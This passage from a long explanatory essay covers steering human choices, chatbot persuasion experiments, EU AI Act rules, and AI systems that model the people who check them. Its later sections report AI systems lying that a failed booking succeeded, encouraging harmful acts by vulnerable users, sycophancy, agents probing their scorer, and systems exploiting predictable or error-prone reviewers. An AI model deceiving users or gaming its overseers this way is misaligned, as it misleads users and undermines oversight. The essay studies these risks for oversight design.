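A group can prevent this kind of copying by having everyone record a judgment before seeing anyone else's. The music and party experiments support this fairly directly because results varied less when participants could not see earlier choices.

Private votes can also be more accurate. If the nine members of a panel make independent judgments that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time when they vote privately, but 84% when they vote in turn and follow the counting rule from the 1,001-person example. Copying also makes a mistaken decision harder to notice, because the vote may be unanimous even if several members privately disagree.

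But private votes make the group easier to predict for anyone who knows how its members lean. In the example with 1,001 voters, secrecy raises the accuracy of the best forecast from 60% to 99.9%. Voting aloud would make the group less predictable, but only by letting the luck of who votes first override what most members think, much as a coin toss would.

These experiments are less direct evidence about groups whose members record private judgments and then discuss them, because they compared people who saw earlier choices with people who didn't, and nobody exchanged arguments. Recording first judgments should at least preserve members' original views, and if members also write down their reasons, they are less likely to leave out a problem that only one of them noticed. But recording judgments can't make them independent if all the members relied on the same misleading summary.

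Seeing other people's choices can also help when there are too many options to examine. Van de Rijt suggests that later participants in the music market used the download counts to find good songs that early participants had missed among the 48. A reviewer with only one request to approve or reject needs that help less.

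## Steering choices with and without accurate prediction

Steering means changing what people see or receive so that they choose what the steerer wants. For example, publishing a false popularity ranking can work even if the publisher doesn't know what any particular person likes. A steerer needs to know how people tend to respond to a change, but rough knowledge can be enough, and a steerer who sees people's responses can learn from them.

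### Changing a result without foreseeing who will change

Suppose a million people are about to vote, 50.5% for yes and 49.5% for no. A campaign sends everyone a message that makes 2 in 100 yes voters switch sides and has no effect on anyone else. The 10,100 people who switch turn a win for yes into a win for no, by 505,100 votes to 494,900. The campaign doesn't know who will switch. A forecaster who assumed everybody would ignore the message would predict 99% of the votes correctly but get the result wrong.

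The campaign only needs to know the message's average effect, which it can estimate by sending the message to a random half of a test group and comparing how the two halves vote. Because the message changes the yes vote by only about one percentage point, the campaign would need nearly 40,000 people in each half to detect the effect reliably, but it needs no information about them except their votes.

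Forecasting how people will vote is a separate problem from estimating how much a message will sway them. Suppose the message leaves a committed voter's chance of voting yes at 98% but lowers a wavering voter's chance from 50% to 40%. The committed voter is much easier to predict, but only the wavering voter is worth contacting. A campaign that contacted the people whose votes it could forecast most confidently would waste most of its messages.

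### Training a program to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three simple tasks. In one task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice, they saw a smiling face if they had earned a cent and a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, the steering program set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and it was trained to make people choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

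The researchers first trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, using data from 484 people who had played without a steering program. The steering program then practised on this network as a simulated player, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. It earned a point whenever the simulated player chose the target, and gradually learned which arrangements of rewards worked.

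Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues tried the steering program on 157 new people. As each person played, the neural network kept a running summary of their choices and rewards, which the steering program used to place the next rewards. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. The gap might be because the new people differed from those in the training data. The steering program may also have created situations that were rare in that data, where the simulated player predicted people's choices poorly.

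The program succeeded by controlling which rewards people found. It put several rewards on the target square at the start, and once someone had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one, where they would go unnoticed. Some players often tried the other square once, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The program learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. The squares had equal numbers of rewards, but the target seemed to be rewarded more often, so preferring it was a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

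This kind of steering required a realistic model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another steering program on Q-learning, a standard formula in which a player estimates each option's value from past rewards and favours the option with the higher estimate. That program got Q-learning players to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the simulated human player chose it only 58.1% of the time. The program trained for people got Q-learning players to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

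However, the program needed no information about a particular person before the session began. By steering people toward the target, it also made them easier to predict, much as a performative prediction can. Someone who always guessed that players would choose the target would have been right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for players with no preference.

In another task, the steering program had no information about the individual, even during the session. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared in 90% of the 350 rounds, and not press it for a rare one. The program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. In a test on 139 people, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5, when the order was random, to 11.7. It showed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake.

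The last task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to pass to the program. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the program chose what share to give back. A version designed to earn as much as possible gave back a lot at first, which encouraged people to pass on more, and then cut its repayments sharply. It earned significantly more than a program that gave back random shares. But random shares average half of the money, so a program that kept more than half each time might also have outearned the random one.

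Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the players' total earnings as equal as possible. It produced a smaller earnings gap than either of the other programs, so the same method can also steer people towards fair outcomes.

### Who is easiest to steer

People can differ widely around an average such as 70%. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the two-option task and the rare-shapes task using very small neural networks, which are easier to interpret. They used each network to calculate where a person's preference would settle if one option repeatedly gave no reward. In the two-option task, steering moved this settling point from a slight preference for one option to a clear preference for the other.

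The settling point before steering correlated at −0.60 with susceptibility. About 36% of people resisted, and they had started out close to indifferent between the options. A correlation of this size would help guess who is at risk, but some of it may be unavoidable if susceptibility means how far a person's preference moved, because those who started furthest from the target had the most room to move.

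George and colleagues also propose an audit for systems that control rewards, such as apps that decide when to give users points. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log, calculate the user's settling point and flag anyone whose settling point had drifted outside the normal range. To establish that range, the auditor would need records from a period without steering. A flag wouldn't prove manipulation, because preferences also drift when one option becomes better. George and colleagues describe the audit as deployable, but their evidence comes from two laboratory tasks, and they presented it in a workshop paper, which usually receives less scrutiny than a journal article.

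### The Choice Engineering Competition

The task with two squares comes from an academic competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to arrange rewards so that people would choose a target as often as possible in 100 rounds. Entrants could use a quantitative model of learning or a rule of thumb from psychology, such as the idea that first impressions count most. The organisers judged two tracks separately. Entrants in the static track had to fix all the rewards in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted a program that could react to each choice.

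Dan and Loewenstein first showed in simulations how much a good model could help. They tested a simulated Q-learning player with rewards arranged for that player and with rewards arranged for a different model of learning. They also tried a rule of thumb that put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end.

| How the rewards were arranged | Target chosen, rewards fixed in advance | Target chosen, rewards adapted to choices |
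|---|---|---|
| Using the correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| Using a wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Using the rule of thumb | 55% | Not tested |

Even a program that tracked every choice had almost no effect when it used the wrong model. A precise model is therefore useful only if it describes the player well. The competition tested whether existing models describe people well enough.

Two papers seem to disagree about which method worked best. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers conclude that using quantitative models was the most successful. But in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem report that their program, RaCaS, used a rule of thumb and beat every other entry. People chose its target 69.8% of the time.

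The two claims seem to concern different tracks, so both can be true. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track, though its score was also higher than every score in the static track. The organisers' conclusion fits the static track, which they had described in a 2023 preprint. Shani-Narkiss's team also entered that track, with a fixed schedule based on rules of thumb. *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by a team member, reports that this schedule scored about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's score. So a quantitative model probably won the static track, but by too little to show that it was better than a good rule of thumb.

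The idea behind RaCaS is that people like to find and follow patterns. For the first 11 rounds, it rewarded every second choice of the target. It then widened the gap between rewards until it rewarded only every fifth choice, and narrowed the gap again towards the end. If someone tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. RaCaS placed many of the other option's rewards in rounds when the target would also give a reward, so people who followed the pattern never saw them. It left the rest for the final rounds.

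Ordinary learning from rewards could explain at least part of people's preference for the target more simply than a liking for patterns. People found about 25 rewards on average, about three-quarters of them from the target. This means that the target gave a reward roughly 27% of the times they chose it, and the other option roughly 21%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their experiment whether people wanted predictability, a feeling of control or something else.

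The steering also cost people money. On average, they earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

RaCaS steered people about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' program did in the same task, without a neural network or the data from 484 earlier players that their program used. The comparison isn't exact because the two programs were tested on different people, but it suggests that someone with good intuition about human behaviour can sometimes match a trained model. A fixed schedule reached 64%, so most of the effect was possible without watching what the person chose.

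### Learning from responses

Feedback during an interaction can make up for knowledge the steerer lacked at the start. Suppose that half of a shop's customers return only if they get a reminder, and the other half only if they get a discount. If the shop knows nothing about its customers and can send each of them only one message, it will bring back half of them. If it knows each customer's type, it can bring back all of them. It can also do so without this knowledge if it sends everyone a reminder and then offers a discount to those who don't respond, even though it can predict how a given customer will respond to the reminder no better than chance.

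A steerer can use feedback in this way when it can see people's responses, try again and tolerate failed attempts. These conditions hold in a game with 100 rounds or an app that someone opens every day, but not for a single vote. A campaign can't send a better message to someone who has already voted, although it can use the responses of people it contacted earlier to improve its messages to others.

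Feedback also works only if the steerer interprets it correctly. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the adaptive program with the wrong model failed even though it received data on every choice. The shop would also fail if it assumed that customers who ignored the reminder had moved away, and so gave up on them.

Changing someone's behaviour for one session may also be much easier than changing it for good. *Rooted in Choice*, a researcher's post about people's individual biases towards particular options, argues that measuring such a bias takes little effort and gives stable results. Changing the bias through feedback takes more effort, and the change may not last. Someone who wants to profit from a person's habits may therefore do better by predicting those habits than by trying to change them.

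### Chatbots and personal information

A conversation provides plenty of feedback, since each reply can show which arguments a person accepts. Many people have worried that chatbots will be especially persuasive if they also have personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

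The researchers gave the models personal information in several ways. The simplest was to include the participant's first rating and their explanation of it in the model's instructions. They also trained some models on conversations paired with these details and nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment.

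| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising of at least 12 replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a written message | 2.9–3.6 |

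To select replies, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. Predicting the effect of an argument did help, at least with the open models. Knowing more about the participant made much less difference.

Personal information may have had only a small effect because participants revealed what mattered to them during the conversation. If someone tells a model that they worry about a policy's cost, it can address that worry without having their personal data. This fits with the advantage of conversations over written messages. However, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another study in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats worked better than a single generic message. All of them moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. In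 that study, what participants revealed in conversation can't explain why personalisation failed to help. The same facts may persuade most people, so there is little to gain from choosing different ones for each person.

These experiments also used limited personal information. A system with years of someone's messages might do better than one with an opinion and nine facts, much as Park and colleagues' simulations improved far more with a two-hour interview than with demographics. But better predictions of what people think wouldn't necessarily show what would change their minds.

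Making factual claims seems to have been the models' most effective way to persuade people, whether or not the claims were true. The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Participants chatted by text with a model or a human and weren't told which. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking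 to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The models could persuade people without a different plan for each person. In the opinion experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information. The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. A typical reply from a model had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

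This limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The groups of humans and models that made more of these claims were also more persuasive. That doesn't prove that the claims were the reason, because the limit also changed the length and pace of the conversation. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

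The researchers also measured donations. After talking to a model or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. Here too, the model used one strategy for everyone, explaining what donations achieve.

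### From the laboratory to consequential choices

Large effects in an experiment can shrink or disappear elsewhere. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. They compare this with research on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A review they cite estimates that nudges have an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, after allowing for journals' tendency to publish successes.

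The competition was unusually favourable to steering because the options were equally good, a bad choice cost a cent, and the program controlled everything that players learned about the options. A technique that multiplies the odds of choosing the target by 2.33 would raise a 50% chance to 70%, as in the competition, but a 1% chance only to 2.3%. People with strong reasons for their choice may therefore be hard to steer with a technique that works well on people who don't care which option they choose. Even so, an extra 1.3 percentage points could matter to someone who can reach a million people.

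Changing someone's opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites earlier work in which a chatbot's effects on attitudes and actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation experiment is better evidence about behaviour, but giving up part of an unexpected £1 is a small sacrifice. The researchers warn that the results may differ for votes, large donations or health decisions.

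Studies of elections have measured voting preferences more directly. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the American presidential race in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a preference scale after about six minutes. This doesn't show how many votes would change, because the shift might come from many people becoming slightly less certain and still voting for Trump.

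Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. By about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A temporary effect is enough if the decision follows immediately, as when someone is about to approve a payment. A change of opinion may need repeated conversations to last until an election, but the experiments did not test whether repetition would sustain it.

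A persuader also has to get people's attention. The opinion conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. A chatbot that contacts strangers will rarely get that much time, but one that people already use every day might.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some forms of steering. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm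 by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

These bans do not depend on whether a system predicts people accurately or holds data about them, so they can apply to steering that the GDPR's rules on profiling would not cover, such as a deceptive message that is the same for everyone. But their conditions exclude many cases. RaCaS misled people about which option paid more, but its victims lost only a few cents. A chatbot that invents facts to win a £1 donation is deceptive, but the harm is hardly significant. If a chatbot changes someone's mind with accurate facts, it is hard to argue that it has impaired their ability to decide.

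It may also be difficult to prove that a technique changed any particular person's decision. In the close-vote example, an experiment could show that the message changed about 10,000 votes without identifying whose. Article 5 covers the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so regulators might be able to rely on this kind of evidence.

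## AI systems that model the people who check them

An AI system whose work needs approval can get it by doing the work well, or by producing whatever its reviewers tend to approve. For example, if reviewers never open the attachments to a report, irrelevant attachments will help it pass as much as good evidence would. The hope that people can prevent this by being hard to predict depends on three claims:

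1. A system that can forecast its overseers' verdicts can choose outputs that pass without being good.
2. It cannot do this if the verdicts are hard to forecast.
3. People can keep their verdicts hard to forecast.

There is good evidence that AI systems can win approval without doing good work. But they often need only a rough idea of what most reviewers approve, and people struggle to make their verdicts less predictable without making them worse.

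### How training on approval works

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Collecting human ratings for every reply during training would cost too much, so developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

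A common kind of reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If replies A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the forecast probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A difference of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 75%, or odds of three to one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training turns these preferences into behaviour. In its idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

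Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before this training the chatbot would agree 20% of the time and otherwise correct the user. If agreeing replies all score 1.1 higher than corrections and *β* is 1, training triples the odds of agreement from 1:4 to 3:4, so the chatbot agrees 43% of the time. If *β* is 2, it agrees 69% of the time. If people instead preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would fall to 8% with *β* at 1.

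A chatbot trained on human ratings can pick up habits that earned high scores without modeling what its raters think. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that systems trained this way probably have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including manipulation.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is the best-studied way a chatbot can please people without being right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites two results from 2025. Fanous and colleagues found that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. Wang and colleagues found that a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

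Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage this. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Optimising for predicted approval, by generating many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one, made agreement with the user's error more common on those questions and less common on the remaining majority.

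People may also give lower ratings to a more accurate assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one language model under different instructions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The model answered correctly 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then each talked with one of these versions, or a milder sycophantic one, about emails they had written or policy questions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

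However, people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so they seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they liked extra flattery. The policy questions also had no agreed right answers. The ratings therefore show that approval and accuracy can differ, but not that people knowingly approve wrong answers.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Training on human preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

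*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text deferred to claims in a question, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer if a user simply objected to it. Later versions of all five model families gave in more often.

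Yang and colleagues found that similar text-predicting models gave up 59–78% of their correct answers, but the simulated users in that study made increasingly forceful arguments. Both teams tested models with at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

The preferences themselves also seem less biased towards flattery than many people assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In the one with the largest bias, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%, with the rest tied. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

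A weak preference can still matter if training optimises for it strongly enough. In the earlier example, if the odds were 36 to 25 in favour of agreement, agreement would rise from 20% to only 26% with *β* at 1, but to about 52% with *β* at 4.

Information about the user can increase sycophancy even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question designed for that user, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points. A conversation with a different user also raised it, so tailoring replies to the individual seems to explain only part of the increase. Training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

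### Training on users' reactions

Training directly on users' reactions can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

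In another task, users described harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and some of them gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to go ahead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

This is the clearest evidence that a system can learn whose approval it can win with bad outputs. But a language model simulated the users, and the researchers deliberately included signs of vulnerability, such as gullibility, in the users' background information, so real users may be harder to tell apart.

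Evidence from human evaluators is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF led people to approve more answers even though the answers were hardly more accurate. A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The task was to answer questions about long stories, but the code gave the reward model none of the story and, in about 87% of cases, gave the language model too little of it to work out the answer.

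When the critics fixed these problems in one of the experiments and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The failed bookings and the shortened stories suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when a system can't do the task and its reviewer can't tell that it failed. The same training can encourage good work when such work is possible and reviewers can recognise it.

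Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand how their automatic scorer worked.

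### Mistakes that most reviewers share

A system can win approval for flawed work without forecasting each reviewer's verdict if most reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers approve all clear, correct reports, 90% of convincing reports that contain a hidden error, and only 70% of correct reports that admit uncertainty. A system that can't produce a clear, correct report will get approval more often with a convincing but flawed report than with a correct one that admits uncertainty, whoever reads it.

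Making the verdicts more random doesn't change this. If reviewers reverse a share *r* of their verdicts at random, an approval rate of *a* becomes *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*a*.

| Type of report | Approved, no reversals | Approved, 20% reversed | Approved, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Convincing, with a hidden error | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| Correct, but admits uncertainty | 70% | 62% | 54% |
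| Obviously wrong | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Individual verdicts become harder to predict, but the order of the approval rates stays the same. The report with the hidden error is still more likely to be approved than the one that admits uncertainty.

The random reversals also make it harder to teach a system what good work is. With 20% of verdicts reversed, the gap in approval between clear, correct reports and obviously wrong ones shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, and with 40% reversed, it shrinks to 20. A developer would need 13.5 times as many verdicts to measure the 20-point gap with the same relative precision as the 60-point gap.

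*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this kind of damage by reversing some of the human preferences used to train two reward models. Reversing 16% of the preferences for one model and 33% for the other halved the average difference between their scores for preferred and rejected replies. Developers might not notice, because the usual accuracy measure changed much less, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the preferences were reversed.

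Reversing the 30% of preferences where the replies were closest in quality nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. This is awkward for reviewers who want to be unpredictable, because close cases are where they lose least by tossing a coin. (A coin would reverse only about half of those verdicts, so it would do less damage than in Wu's test.)

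Human verdicts are already quite noisy. Wu cites a 63% rate of agreement between researchers and the paid raters in a widely used preference dataset. Two people who would otherwise always agree would match about that often if each reversed a quarter of their verdicts at random. Reward models can still learn to predict those preferences better than chance, so this much disagreement doesn't hide what raters tend to like.

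### When unpredictable verdicts would help

A system's uncertainty about individual verdicts is more useful to overseers when a rejection has serious consequences for the system. Suppose that, measured by its own goals, a system gains one point if a reviewer approves a harmful request but loses nine if the reviewer rejects it and investigates. If reviewers approve 80% of such requests and the system can't tell which, it loses one point per attempt on average. If it can forecast every verdict, it can submit only the requests that will pass and gain a point each time.

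In this case, keeping verdicts hard to predict would protect oversight even though the system knows the average approval rate. But this depends on rejection being a real setback for the system, and during training it often isn't, because the system can produce thousands of rejected drafts and learn from them. Choosing at random which outputs to check can also create uncertainty, without making the verdicts worse.

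Reviewers can't easily make their verdicts hard to predict. Their past decisions show which requests they tend to approve, and training an AI system on approval uses this information. People who try to randomise in their heads leave patterns, and reviewers who toss a coin set aside their reasons for approving or rejecting a request. Reviewers avoid both problems when they use evidence the system doesn't have, such as a supplier's answer to a phone call.

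But gathering such evidence takes time, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Someone who checks 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At that pace, most people would probably fall back on habits, which are easy for an AI system to learn to predict.

### Why predictable overseers are useful

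Because human verdicts can be predicted, a reward model can learn from a limited number of them and guide a system's behaviour in millions of other cases. If verdicts were impossible to predict, developers would need a person to judge every output or would have to train systems without human judgement.

Some researchers hope to predict what people would conclude after careful thought. They could collect many quick judgements and a smaller number of slow ones, then train a model to forecast the slow ones. Suppose a committee has time to consider 500 requests a year, while AI agents submit 100,000. If a model forecasts the committee's considered verdicts with 95% accuracy, and hurried reviewers match them 85% of the time, using the forecasts instead of hurried reviewers would avoid about 10,000 mistakes a year. The model could also send the committee the requests with the least certain forecasts.

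A predictable bias is also easier to correct than a random one. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a chatbot agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of exactly 1.1 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 20%. They haven't tested this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method requires reliably detecting agreement with false beliefs, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

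The main danger is that a system will find outputs that the forecasting model gets wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts approval for one in 100 bad drafts. If a system produces 200 bad drafts, there is an 87% chance that the model makes this error on at least one of them, and the system submits the draft with the highest predicted approval. A model that is 99% accurate on ordinary bad drafts can therefore be a poor defence against a system that searches for its errors.

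Wu found a related problem when using reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies. When half of the preferences used to train a reward model were reversed, the replies it chose were no better than random ones, but its scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Developers therefore need new human judgments of the highest-scoring outputs, since checking randomly chosen outputs could miss most of these failures.

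### Recognising manipulation

Human verdicts help only if the overseers can recognise when a system is misleading them. Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a more capable agent may use strategies that people couldn't recognise in advance. Someone in the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't know that it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics. Similarly, an overseer might read every word of a manipulative plan without seeing how it would work.

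Checking can be much easier than inventing. Someone from the 11th century could feel the cold air from a running cooling machine without knowing how to build one, and a reviewer can test a program without being able to write it. Checking helps most when results appear quickly and mistakes are reversible. It is less reassuring when a reviewer has to approve an irreversible action or judge a long argument with no obvious test.

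Another AI system could help by estimating how a message will affect the reviewer. Suppose a message would lead a reviewer to approve 95% of good requests and 95% of bad ones. Approval would then be no evidence that a request is good. If the system could predict this, it could warn the reviewer or suggest a more balanced description.

The assistant would need to understand persuasion about as well as the system that wrote the message, and the reviewer would need reason to trust it. It would also have to distinguish manipulation from a good argument, since both can change a person's mind in a predictable direction. That is especially hard for moral or political questions, where people may disagree about what counts as a better judgement.

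*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists predictable weaknesses of human oversight, such as fatigue and too much trust in automation, and cites tests in which models swayed people's decisions without being detected.

People can fail to notice that someone has changed their verdict. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. The page didn't show the two replies side by side, which would have made the swap easier to spot. An overseer who sees only a summary of an earlier decision could also fail to notice that it had been changed.

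### What a panel would add

A panel has several chances to notice a problem if its members record their first judgements privately. If a misleading report fools each of nine reviewers 70% of the time, independently, a majority vote approves it 90% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. But the chance that it fools all nine is 4%, so the panel would do much better if any objection led to a closer examination.

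Under this rule, if each of the nine reviewers mistakenly objects to 5% of good reports, 37% of good reports will get an unnecessary second look. The rule may also fail if all nine reviewers rely on the same misleading summary.

Reviewers could also help detect steering by recording a private verdict on the evidence before reading the system's explanation, then a second verdict afterwards. If the explanations consistently moved them towards approving reports that later turned out to be wrong, comparing the verdicts would reveal this even if no reviewer had felt manipulated. A change of mind alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good explanation should sometimes change people's minds.

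### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of its requirements apply to the companies that provide these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system must come with what its overseers need to:

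- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article doesn't require overseers to be unpredictable or specifically mention systems that model them. Its warning about relying too much on automated outputs is relevant to persuasive systems, but knowing about this risk may not be enough to help someone spot a well-hidden mistake. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes doubts about whether people can oversee AI effectively, even though they are expected to detect inaccurate outputs, malfunctions and risks to fundamental rights.

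Article 14 comes closest to requiring a panel in its rules on identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate.

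## Random inspection as a remedy for predictable checking

An overseer who can't check everything can pick cases at random, so that the checks are hard to predict, and still judge each chosen case carefully. Experiments with officials, drivers and fish sellers suggest that audits deter violations and that unpredictable checks often work better than predictable ones. These results are harder to apply to AI systems, mainly because a check may miss what is wrong.

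### Random selection and random standards

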